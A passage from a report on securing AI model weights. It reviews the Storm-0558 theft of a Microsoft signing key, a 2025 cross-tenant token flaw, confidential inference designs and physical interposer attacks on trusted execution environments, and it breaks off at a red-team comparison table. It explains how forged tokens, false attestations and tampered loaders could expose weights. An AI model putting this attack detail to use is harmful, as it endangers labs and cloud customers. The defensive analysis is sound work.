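The task force asked the agency to distinguish "smart risks" from shortcuts and waivers that endanger its work for too little benefit, and to care as much about securing its systems as about running them. Its strictest proposal was to physically and logically separate the knowledge, tools and people involved with attack tools and exploits for unknown software flaws, and to limit access to those who need it. This would slow developers who reuse each other's code, but the task force thought the threat exceptional enough to justify it. It also blamed cultural resistance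 and choices about resources for the slow spread of monitoring to systems off the main network. Concern about speed seems unlikely to explain that resistance, since monitoring runs in the background and requires little from the people being monitored.

The agency lost far more working time to the leak than it would have spent on monitoring. Weber told the District Court in 2022 that DevLAN "ceased to exist" on the day of the first release. The FBI took every machine attached to it, and in the first week managers were looking for any laptops developers could write code on. The agency stopped using everything his branch had written. Developers rewrote some tools from scratch, but the agency never regained other capabilities. Prosecutors put the cost to the CIA at hundreds of millions of dollars.

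These losses make the old priorities look worse than they may have looked in 2015, when the tools were supporting operations against terrorist groups and fast work had real benefits. Nobody has published a figure for those benefits, so any comparison with the losses is incomplete. The comparison also depends on which rules an organization adds. Separating every project from every other would have changed how the developers worked all day, but requiring a second approval to open the backups would have taken them a few minutes on the rare days when someone needed to restore one.

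## Microsoft, 2023: a stolen signing key and the cloud provider's control plane

Joshua Schulte could restore his old rights because he controlled the server that the CIA's access rules ran on. Every company that rents computers from a cloud provider gives outsiders similar control, because the provider runs the systems that enforce the company's rules. In 2023 a group of intruders used a key they had stolen from Microsoft at an unknown date to pose as Microsoft's customers. They read email at 22 organizations without needing to break into those organizations' networks.

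### What the customer decides and what the provider runs

A tenant is one customer's isolated share of a provider's cloud. Inside it, the customer creates machines, writes network rules and lists the accounts that may read each file. The provider owns the hardware and runs the software that carries out those decisions.

| System | What the customer decides | What the provider keeps | What an intruder could do with the provider's part |
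|---|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Who has an account and which checks a login must pass | The keys that sign proof of a login | Pose as any user, including administrators |
| Hypervisor, which divides a physical machine into virtual ones | What runs in its virtual machines | The hypervisor and the machine under it | Read the memory of a running virtual machine, unless the hardware prevents it |
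| Storage | Which accounts and networks may read a file | The disks and the software that checks requests | Skip the check or copy the disks |
| Key management | Which accounts may use a key | The systems that hold the key | Decrypt files against the customer's rules |
| Support staff | Sometimes, whether an engineer may look at its data | Hiring, repair tools and internal permissions | Use a repair tool to look inside the tenant |
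| Management interfaces | Which machines, rules and permissions to ask for | The software that applies them | Change the rules directly |

Suppose a lab allows only its training machines to connect to the checkpoint store. In its own data center, the lab might enforce this with a firewall it owns. In a cloud, the rule is an entry in the provider's management system, and the provider's software on each physical machine blocks traffic that doesn't match the entry. Someone who controls the management system can edit the entry.

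Providers divide these powers among many teams, so a single employee or intruder is unlikely to hold all of them. But the other systems rely on the identity service to verify who is making a request. An intruder who can forge identities doesn't have to touch the hypervisor or the disks, because he can ask for the file as an authorized user.

### A key that could vouch for anyone

The fullest account of the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a public-private panel that examined major cyber incidents for the US government, interviewed 20 organizations and had Microsoft's full cooperation. Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558 and describes them as a China-based group with espionage aims. Google told the Board it had linked at least one entity tied to the group to the 2009 Operation Aurora, and the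 Board also reports a link to the 2011 theft of RSA's SecurID seeds. If those links are right, some of the same people had been collecting login secrets for more than a decade.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's cloud, the identity service issues a token, a short statement of who the user is, signed with a private key. The mail server checks the signature against a published public key and does not ask for the password again. Anyone with a copy of the private key can forge tokens on their own computer. Passwords, second factors and device checks don't stop a forger, because they apply at login, which the forger skips.

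Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this because it had difficulty strengthening the consumer key system. That system was more than 20 years old, and staff changed its keys by hand and infrequently. After a manual change contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped changing the consumer keys. It had no alarm for old keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

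Microsoft could have made the stolen key useless at any time, which a lab cannot do with stolen weights. Microsoft's leading theory is that the key was stolen after April 2021. If so, and if Microsoft had retired the key on schedule in March 2021, it would no longer have worked when it was stolen.

### Why business email accepted a consumer key

The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how it came to open business and government ones as well:

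1. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business public keys in one place, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account.
2. It told developers in its documentation to check which kind of account each key could vouch for. The software library it gave them checked only that the signature was genuine.
3. In 2022 the developers of the mail system switched to the shared list of keys. They assumed that the library did the whole check, so they did not add their own.
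4. Business email then accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for organizations. Microsoft is confident that the group used the key only for email, but the Board found that the key could also have opened other Microsoft and outside applications that accepted its signature. The Board doesn't say whether these included Azure's file storage, so it's unclear from this case whether the key would have opened a checkpoint store on Azure.

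### The customer that noticed

Storm-0558 got into 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. It read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft thinks the group chose few targets to lower the risk of detection.

The State Department detected the intrusion on June 15, 2023. It had paid for a premium license that included a log of every access to a mailbox, and its analysts had used this log to build an alarm, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access by applications. The alarm had been wrong before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft on June 16. For ten days Microsoft assumed the intruders had stolen logins or compromised devices. On June 26 it realized the intruders were signing tokens with its key.

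After Microsoft disabled the key, no genuine system used it, so every signature made with it was a forgery. This helped investigators identify the victims. Most victims could see much less because they had not bought the premium log, and Microsoft could not supply records it had never collected for them. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had taken data on June 21, but later logs showed access from June 6. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to May 15, which is about as far back as logs kept for the standard 30 days would reach in mid-June. The Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier.

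A lab that rents its enclave would depend just as much on the provider's records. The Board recommended that providers log all access to customers' business data, including their own access, share those logs at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months. State's method should be easier to apply to weights than to email, because very few programs have reason to read a checkpoint and a new program doing so would stand out.

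### How the key got out

Nobody outside Storm-0558 knows how the group obtained the key. Microsoft kept its signing system in what it calls a "highly isolated and restricted production environment", which keys were not supposed to leave. Employees needed background checks, dedicated accounts, special workstations and hardware tokens to enter it, and could not use email or browse the web there.

In September 2023 Microsoft gave a probable explanation. The consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory that engineers use to find the fault. The software that should have removed secrets from the dump missed the key. Staff then moved the dump to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, where Storm-0558 could read it using an engineer's account.

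The group had taken over an engineer's account that year. The Board reports that the engineer came from Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase and got into the corporate network when Microsoft issued the engineer credentials. The group looked for documents on identity systems and Azure management.

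No evidence supported the rest of the explanation. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct its public account until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. It had investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. It no longer had logs that could show a theft in 2021. Its leading theory is still that staff mistakes let the key out and that the intruders found it through the engineer's account. The Board also considers it an open question whether the intruders took other keys.

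Although the crash dump theory is unproven, it describes a risk that also applies to weight enclaves. Microsoft has confirmed that its rules at the time did not forbid moving dumps out of the signing environment. A program that runs a model has the weights in memory, so a full dump of it contains them, and the engineers who want to examine the dump may work outside the enclave. Dumps are therefore another outward flow, along with metrics and new checkpoints. A dump containing terabytes of weights should be conspicuous, unlike a signing key, which typically takes up a few hundred bytes or less and is easy to overlook in a large file. A lab could still forbid taking dumps out of production at all, as Microsoft says it now does.

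The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security. It compared Microsoft with other cloud providers and listed controls that at least one of them already used.

| Control | What it would have changed in 2023 | Provider the Board describes |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, automatic replacement of keys | The 2016 key would have stopped working years earlier | Google, where possible |
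| A record of every token issued | Mail servers could have rejected tokens that Microsoft never issued | Google, as far as possible |
| Separate keys for each customer | One stolen key would have opened one customer's accounts | Amazon, Oracle |
| One shared library for checking tokens | Microsoft could have enforced the same check everywhere and repaired it once | Not named |
| A hidden mark in genuine tokens | Forged tokens without the mark could have set off an alarm | Not named |

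A record of issued tokens doesn't work for outside services that merely rely on the provider's logins, and a careful forger could copy a hidden mark. Separate keys seem most valuable to a lab, because the theft of another customer's key would not affect it. Only the provider can adopt these controls, so a customer can get them only by choosing a provider that has them.

### A flaw that crossed tenants, 2025

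Microsoft repaired the mail flaw in 2023, but two years later Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a similar one in a different part of its identity system. He specializes in Entra ID, the login service in OpenAI's 2024 design. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes how he found the flaw while preparing conference talks.

Microsoft's services use special tokens to act for users when they communicate with each other. Mollema could request one of these in his test tenant. An old interface for managing Entra ID accounts accepted it without checking which tenant it came from, so he could act as any user in another tenant, including its most powerful administrators. The flaw was much like the one in 2023, when the mail servers checked that a signature was genuine but not which accounts the key was valid for.

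No setting would have protected customers from the special tokens, which bypassed the login policies that organizations set. Microsoft kept no log when it issued one, and the old interface did not record what people read through it. Changes usually left an audit record, but it would have looked like the work of a legitimate administrator to anyone who didn't know what signs to look for.

Such an administrator can also grant himself rights over everything the organization runs in Azure. If an enclave on Azure relied on Entra ID for its permissions, an intruder using this flaw could have given himself access to the weight store and then relaxed the network rules around it. Private connections to the storage would not have been an independent barrier, because the administrator controls them too. But the intruder would have needed to make several changes, and each would probably have left a record.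 A lab that sent those records to a separate team, and raised an alarm at any change to the weight store's permissions, would have had some chance of noticing before the intruder finished copying several terabytes.

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025. Microsoft fixed it worldwide within three days, added further restrictions on August 6 and published a notice on September 4, which The Stack (2025) called "bare-bones". According to Mollema, Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. This is somewhat reassuring, but Mollema doesn't report how far back the search went, and customers had no log of reads to check the finding against. He also criticized Microsoft for not disclosing how many of its services still use such tokens.

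He tested the flaw only on tenants he was allowed to use. He thought an attacker was unlikely to be able to use it to get from the public cloud into Microsoft's national clouds (separate versions for particular countries), because those have their own signing keys.

### In through a test tenant

The separation between tenants failed in a more ordinary way in late November 2023, when a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard got into the company's email. The US and UK governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, spreading the attempts over many home internet connections to avoid attention. One password worked on an old test tenant account that did not require a second factor.

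Microsoft found that the test tenant had an old test application with elevated access to the corporate environment. The intruders took over this application, created more of their own and gave those permission to read corporate mailboxes. Although the tenants were separate, the original application was authorized to cross between them.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12 and disclosed it a week later (Microsoft, 2024). The intruders had read mail belonging to senior leaders and to security and legal staff, at first looking for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft said then that it had no evidence they had accessed customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. Seven weeks later, it reported that the group had used information from the stolen email to reach some source code repositories and internal systems (Microsoft, 2024). It still had no evidence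 that the group had compromised the systems it hosts for customers, but this report did not mention AI systems.

Some of the stolen emails contained passwords and other secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned in its emergency directive *ED 24-02* of April 2, 2024 that the intruders were using these secrets to try to get into customers' systems. It told affected federal agencies to replace any exposed credentials immediately and to analyze the stolen emails by the end of the month. A lab that emails its provider a storage credential to get help with a fault would face the same risk, however well it protects the credential on its own systems.

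### What a customer can do

A lab that rents its machines has several defenses against its provider, or against someone who has broken into the provider, but each covers only part of the problem.

Providers usually let customers set the rules for an encryption key in the provider's own key service, but keeping the master key in a system the lab controls is more secure. Copied disks are then useless to a thief without the key, and the lab can stop further decryption by switching the key off. Switching off the key doesn't protect weights that a running machine has already decrypted, which an intruder who controls the hypervisor could read from memory. If the lab's key system relies on the provider to verify identity, an intruder could use a forged token to decrypt the weights, so the system should require proof that the provider can't sign. A failure of the lab's key system would also stop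 the model from loading.

Some providers ask for a customer's approval before a support engineer looks at the customer's data. This guards against curious or careless employees and leaves a record. But the provider's software enforces this rule, so someone who can bypass the software doesn't need approval. Storm-0558 didn't use the support route. Approvals are also likely to become routine, because a customer whose service is down has a strong reason to agree quickly.

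Dedicated hosts are physical machines that the provider reserves for a single customer. They stop another customer from renting space on the same machine and trying to break out of its virtual machine into the lab's. The provider still runs the hypervisor and the management system, so dedicated hosts do little against an intruder who controls those. They would not have helped with either of the forged-identity problems.

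A separate identity tenant for the enclave is probably worth having despite Midnight Blizzard, because an intruder who takes over the accounts that administer a lab's email and office tenant does not automatically control the accounts that control access to the weights. The separation lasts only as long as no account or application has rights in both tenants, and the lab has to check for such links regularly because old ones are easy to forget. A separate tenant doesn't help against a stolen key that can sign for every tenant, or against a flaw like Mollema's.

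Other designs, such as Amazon's Nitro system, remove the operator's login. This protects against the support engineer and anyone who steals the engineer's account. But the host still runs whatever the customer's administrator requests, so the protection also depends on how Amazon verifies that a request comes from the customer. The Board described this part of Amazon's design favorably. Each user or role has its own keys, and each signed request can authorize only one specific action, so a stolen request is much less useful than the tokens Storm-0558 could forge. The customer still relies on Amazon not to change the design, since Amazon writes and updates the software.

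Apart from keys that the lab holds and checks itself, these defenses all run on systems the provider controls. They mostly help against the provider's individual employees and other customers. To defend against an intruder as capable as Storm-0558, which Microsoft failed to notice, a lab needs at least one check that still works when the provider's identity service is wrong.

### The signing key's own enclave

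Microsoft's signing system is itself an enclave that must protect a secret while answering requests around the clock. Microsoft has rebuilt much of it since 2023. During its response to the theft, it replaced its other signing keys with new ones issued from its business infrastructure, which it considered safer than the consumer system.

According to TechTarget, Microsoft completed changes in September 2024 so that a managed service of hardware security modules generates, stores and automatically replaces the keys that sign consumer and business tokens. These modules use a key without revealing it, so the key can't end up in a crash dump.

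Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) reported that the consumer signing service had moved to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware hides from the host, and that the business service was following. By its November 2025 report, Microsoft had moved about 95% of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens. Not every key seems to depend on a hardware module alone, since Microsoft also mentions a Windows feature that isolates part of a machine's memory. The Board had accepted that traditional modules may not be practical at some scales.

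Microsoft still couldn't say which of these changes would have stopped the theft. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) quotes Charlie Bell, Microsoft's security chief, as saying the changes address the methods "we suspect the actor used".

Keeping the key in hardware also doesn't prevent its misuse. An intruder who takes over the signing service can ask for forged tokens until Microsoft expels him. As with a model behind an interface, he can use the key but can't take it away.

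Better storage also doesn't help when a service accepts tokens it should reject. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) reports that by April 2025 Microsoft was checking about 90% of Entra ID tokens with one standard library, the remedy for the mistake in the mail system. Mollema found his flaw three months later, and he didn't need to steal a key to exploit it. It is unclear whether the old interface's tokens were among the remaining 10%. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) warns that attackers now use frontier AI models to find flaws and link them together faster than people can by hand, which makes missing checks in old interfaces more dangerous than they were when a single researcher found this one.

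## Confidential inference: hiding weights from the cloud host

A running model needs its weights decrypted in memory, where an intruder who controls the cloud provider's hypervisor can normally read them. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, is not yet fast enough for large models. Confidential computing is more practical because software decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of hardware that the machine's operator can't read.

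Debugging tools that could pause or watch a program don't work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program, while others, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), is a reference design for running a model this way on someone else's machines. The design can protect users' messages, the model's weights, or both. It covers only inference, so it doesn't protect weights during training or in backups.

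### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a lab wants to run a model on a machine in a provider's data center. The reference design works as follows:

1. The lab encrypts the weights with a data key. It encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays in a key service, and puts the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The provider's software on the host machine starts a TEE containing a small program, the loader. The loader can communicate only through one channel to the host, which passes its messages on.
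3. The hardware measures the software as it starts, recording a hash of each part. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
4. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the hashes and the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved loader. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's public key and sends it back.
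6. The loader recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts the model.

An intruder who controls the host can record this exchange but gets only encrypted weights and an encrypted key. If the intruder starts a loader altered to write the weights to disk, its hash does not match the expected one, and the key service does not release the key. The loader contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it. It also works with many models, so it rarely has to change.

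An attestation shows which code is running, but the code may be running on anyone's machine. An intruder with a copy of the encrypted files could start the genuine loader on genuine hardware of his own. If the key service checked only the code, he would have a working model, though he couldn't read its weights. The key service therefore has to check the machine as well.

### Where to keep the key

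The lab can put the key service in one of three places.

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own key service | Ready to use, sometimes with built-in attestation checks | Anyone who can edit its policy can give himself the key |
| A machine the lab controls elsewhere | The provider can't edit the policy | The lab must build and secure it, check attestations correctly and protect a connection over an outside network |
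| Another program inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example of the weakness in the provider's key service. An intruder takes over the lab's Amazon administrator account, finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, and edits the key's policy so that he can decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. A forged identity, like those Storm-0558 made with Microsoft's key, could have the same effect if the key service accepted it.

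For SL4 and SL5, RAND wants a key that the TEE itself generates and stores, which in effect requires the last option. A lab can also reduce its exposure by keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load a model. If servers load their weights once and then run for weeks, the key service could be offline most of the time, and any request outside the planned hours would be suspicious.

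### Getting the weights onto the accelerator

The processor's TEE doesn't automatically include the accelerator, which is a separate device with its own memory. The weights have to travel between the two.

Some accelerators support confidential computing natively. They keep decrypted data in private memory, turn off debugging features and issue their own attestations. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the main processor passes along data it can't read. Alternatively, a TEE on the processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 has such features. NVIDIA describes a buffer that holds encrypted data moving between the chip and a confidential virtual machine.

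If the accelerator lacks native support for confidential computing, the lab can use the processor's TEE as a bridge. Either the hardware allows only the TEE to reach the accelerator, or the lab treats an entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected area. The second option is simpler but adds an operating system that an intruder might attack. Data also crosses to the accelerator unencrypted in a bridged design, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this approach is "not airtight".

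Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the confidential inference system the company was building for its own use. Not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, so the company put a small loader on a separate virtual machine. The rest of the inference software treats the loader as an accelerator that accepts only signed programs. Engineers can then change most of the inference software freely without putting the weights at risk.

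This version did not yet hide the weights from the host. Anthropic could disable debugging and check the loader's code, but it did not consider the methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator well established, so until they were, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. The design would stop an intruder who had broken into the inference software, but it would not settle the dispute about whether a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could read Claude's weights, because such a team might control the hypervisor.

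Native support also depends on the main processor. Thiergart and colleagues found that on Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after Hopper, memory isolation and code verification rely on a TEE in the main processor and are outside the accelerator's control. An intruder who breaks the processor's protection may therefore undermine the accelerator's too. They want accelerators that can deny the host access regardless of what software the host runs, and cite as a model Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that excludes the main processor from the trusted part. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a lab has to request them while a chip is still being designed.

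### Who builds and approves the loader

Whoever decides which loader is genuine controls what may read the weights. The provider and the users also have a stake in that decision, because a loader designed only to suit the lab could copy users' messages. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that the lab and the provider jointly own the source code or publish it, so that everyone affected can check it for leaks.

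Besides reading the source, reviewers need to check that the finished program matches it, because the program may contain something else. The most convincing check is a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file. One party builds and publishes the loader, and the others build it themselves and compare. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the program into an image for the TEE. Where that is impossible, reviewers can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, which leaves more room for error.

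The tools that build the loader need the same care. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that some SGX build tools came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. They advise starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the loader needs.

In Anthropic's version, several engineers must review a program before a secured server signs it. Google has a similar arrangement, in which a service's identity depends on reviewed code. A trusted execution environment extends this check to machines that another company owns. It also makes the signing server a more valuable target, since an intruder who got a harmful program signed could give it access to the weights.

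### What it adds to a network boundary

A network boundary limits who can connect to a machine, but it doesn't protect against someone who already controls the machine. The table compares network boundaries with confidential inference for a lab that rents its servers.

| What the intruder controls | Network boundary only | Confidential inference added |
|---|---|---|
| The storage bucket | Can read the weights, unless the lab encrypted them | Gets encrypted files |
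| The host's operating system | Can read the weights from memory | Sees encrypted data, if the protection includes the accelerator |
| The provider's hypervisor | Can read the weights from memory | Sees encrypted data, if the hardware encrypts the memory |
| The lab's cloud administrator account | Can change the network rules and copy the weights | Can get the key only if the account controls the key service |
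| The loader or the system that builds it | Can read the weights | Can read the weights |

The main benefit of full confidential inference is that it would put the weights out of reach of many of the provider's staff, leaving mainly those with physical access to the hardware.

The encrypted copies of the weights still need guarding. Because they look harmless, a lab may store them outside the area where it limits outgoing data, and a thief could then take them quickly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief might keep them until he gets the key or somebody breaks the encryption.

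### What an intruder could still exploit

A TEE protects the loader from its surroundings but doesn't make the loader's code correct. The host delivers every file and message the loader receives, so an intruder there can send malformed data to try to trigger a bug, or pose as an outside server that the loader contacts. A successful attack would run the intruder's code inside the protected area, where the weights are readable.

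Fixing such a bug doesn't stop an intruder from running the old loader, which still has a valid signature. The lab has to remove that loader's hash from the key service's list as soon as it retires the version. It must also refuse keys to a TEE running in debug mode, where an observer could watch the decryption.

Weights could also leak through permitted outputs if a harmful program or an undetected bug hid pieces of them in the answers. Anthropic was considering limiting bandwidth on the servers that hold readable weights and requiring a safety classifier to sign a request before the model runs. Thiergart and colleagues also worry about harmful combinations of approved programs, which current accelerators have no defense against.

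A corrupted build process is harder to notice, because every later check succeeds. If an intruder changes the loader before anyone measures it, the hardware will accurately report the hash of the harmful version and the key service will accept it. An independent build can expose the change if the other party's tools are clean, but not if the change is in the source and reviewers missed it.

An unencrypted copy of the weights may also remain from training if the lab trained the model outside a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy once the encrypted version is ready, or doing the final stages of training inside a TEE, which they leave for others to design.

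### Fifty euros and a soldering iron

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on TEEs, all of which use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory.

When server processors encrypt protected memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted pattern. Someone who can watch the connection between the processor and its memory can learn which pattern stands for which value and work out a secret key as the processor uses it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that chip makers accepted this weakness to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, a scale that large models need.

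| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access | Protection broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under 50 euros | Physical access to the motherboard and privileged software access | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory |

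Battering RAM is an attack that tampers with the memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers built it with colleagues at the University of Birmingham, says it works despite Intel's and AMD's software fixes for an earlier attack by the same team. The researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), explain that the attack's board later "turns malicious" at the flip of a switch and redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls.

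SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used WireTap, a passive attack built with second-hand electronics, to extract the key that signs SGX attestations.

TEE.fail extended this method to newer servers. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated signal analyzer. Their device could observe only one of the server's many memory channels, so they modified the operating system to place the data they wanted there. They extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, which let them sign false attestations on any processor. They also passed NVIDIA's check with an attestation from another computer while running the work without protection.

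An intruder might therefore be able to get a lab's data key without entering the provider's data center. He could buy a server, extract its key at home, and send the lab's key service a false attestation for the approved loader. If the service checks only the signature and the hashes, it will release the data key, and he can decrypt any copy of the weights he has. The researchers did not try this on a model, but the key service could not detect the forgery from the attestation alone.

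The chip makers did not dispute the results. Intel answered that its memory encryption doesn't protect against people with physical access, and it did not plan to add an entry to the public catalog of security flaws. It pointed to an integrity mode on newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept to that position in its October 28 notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot repair the encryption of existing chips by updating their internal code.

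AMD reacted the same way. It planned no remedy for the KU Leuven team's attack because the attack was outside AMD's published threat model, as it explained in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). It gave the same answer to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

These replies accurately describe what the companies had promised. But a lab that adopted a TEE to avoid trusting its provider is still exposed to physical attacks by the provider's staff, who have access to the hardware. RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 call for TEEs that protect against physical attacks, which the affected processors do not. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models of commercial accelerators also exclude these attacks.

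Until better hardware arrives, a lab can set its key service to accept only specific processors in buildings it knows to be secure. Intel supports this by letting owners show, during attestation, which machines they control, and Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency projects were adopting location checks or lists of approved processors. An intruder then has to reach a listed machine, for example by recruiting a technician or tampering with a server before delivery.

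Software attacks may not even require physical access to the server. Researchers had already attacked AMD's SEV-SNP with malicious interrupts, signals that make a processor break off its work. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) then showed that software alone can extract the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. Physical security would not stop this attack, so a lab should drop affected processors from its approved list.

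### Speed and scale

The slowdown from confidential inference depends on how much data crosses the protected boundaries. In slides from 2026, Nutanix, which sells cloud infrastructure software, reports that steady inference with a large model on NVIDIA's chips runs 0 to 7% slower, while "load-heavy" work runs 45 to 70% slower. On the processor side, SEV-SNP adds 2 to 8% overhead for work limited by the processor or memory, and up to 60% for some network-dependent work. These are a vendor's summary figures, and Nutanix advises customers to measure their own.

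The pattern makes sense because a loaded model receives short questions and returns short answers, while a lab that keeps switching models on its servers would move terabytes through encryption each time. If every server in the illustrative fleet of 10,000 lost 7% of its output, the lab would need about 750 more servers to compensate. A lab could probably bear that expense for its most valuable model.

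Models too large for one accelerator are harder to protect. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the illustrative 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them, which must constantly exchange data. According to Nutanix, Hopper chips such as the H100 don't protect NVLink, the fast connection between accelerators. NVIDIA's release notes describe a mode that gives each confidential virtual machine a single accelerator, which suits small models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of their design.

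Training depends on those links even more, because the accelerators constantly exchange gradients. Hopper therefore can't keep a large training run confidential throughout. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted links for SL5 and write that gaps remain in current commercial chips. Published evidence doesn't settle whether newer chips support confidential training at frontier scale. A lab that adopted the technology today would most plausibly use it for finished models in rented data centers and protect training by other means.

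### Who uses it by late 2026

Amazon, Google and Microsoft already rent out the components for confidential inference, and Google Cloud has published software that lets an application verify an inference server in a TEE before sending it encrypted prompts. These services are for customers, so they are not evidence that Google protects Gemini's weights this way. The components have not always worked together. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a prototype that protects a conversation all the way from a laptop to an H100, which the group built because it found no ready-made code.

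Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, has gone further with Model Vault Encrypted, which runs inference in a confidential virtual machine. The cloud operator can't read this machine, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains, and an Intel service checks the attestation before the customer sends any data. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the remaining risks: side channels, deep physical access, visible traffic patterns, and the operator's power to stop the service. Its examples of physical attacks, power analysis and probing inside the chip, require far more skill than the interposer attacks did. Cohere presents the product mainly as protection for customers' data, but the same barrier should also protect the weights.

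None of the three largest developers covered here appears to have publicly confirmed by late 2026 that it runs its best models inside TEEs. In 2024 OpenAI wanted to encrypt weights for particular accelerators, so that only chips belonging to authorized parties could decrypt them, but it called the technology nascent and its success "far from given". It announced better weight encryption in 2026 without specifying whether this used the same approach. In June 2025 Anthropic was building its loader but thought it too soon to forecast any particular design. The isolated inference environments on its October 2026 roadmap are a separate measure that could work with or without TEEs.

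One forecaster on an AI safety forum expects this to change soon, with a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027 (*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*). The main attraction would be privacy, since the provider could not read users' questions or hand them over under a subpoena. A thief would have to break the same protections to steal the weights.

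## Red-team exercises: how often internal boundaries held

The thefts from RSA, LastPass, the CIA and Microsoft show how internal boundaries fail but not how often. A company that loses its secrets usually has to tell someone eventually, while an intruder who takes over a laptop, finds no route to the guarded store and gives up seldom makes the news. Counting published breaches therefore overstates how often boundaries fail, although leaving out thefts that nobody noticed has the opposite effect.

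A red-team exercise is better evidence because it is scheduled before anyone knows the outcome. The labs' own exercises would be the most relevant, but OpenAI and Google have announced theirs without publishing results. The most detailed public accounts come from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, whose red team breaks into the networks of federal agencies and infrastructure operators. These organizations don't guard model weights, but their layout is similar to a lab's, with a large office network around a few much more important systems.

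CISA publishes these accounts to teach defenders, so it presumably picks tests with plenty to learn from. The three published tests are not a random sample, and the total number of tests is unknown.

### Five results side by side

Two other public records help fill the gap. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2019) audits a real intrusion at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. The second record is a summary of a US Navy test of Flank Speed, the Navy's cloud service for email and documents, by PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible for such services. The table calls CISA's two infrastructure operators A and B because CISA does not name them.

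| Network | Starting point | Sensitive systems reached | Not reached, and why | Did defenders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
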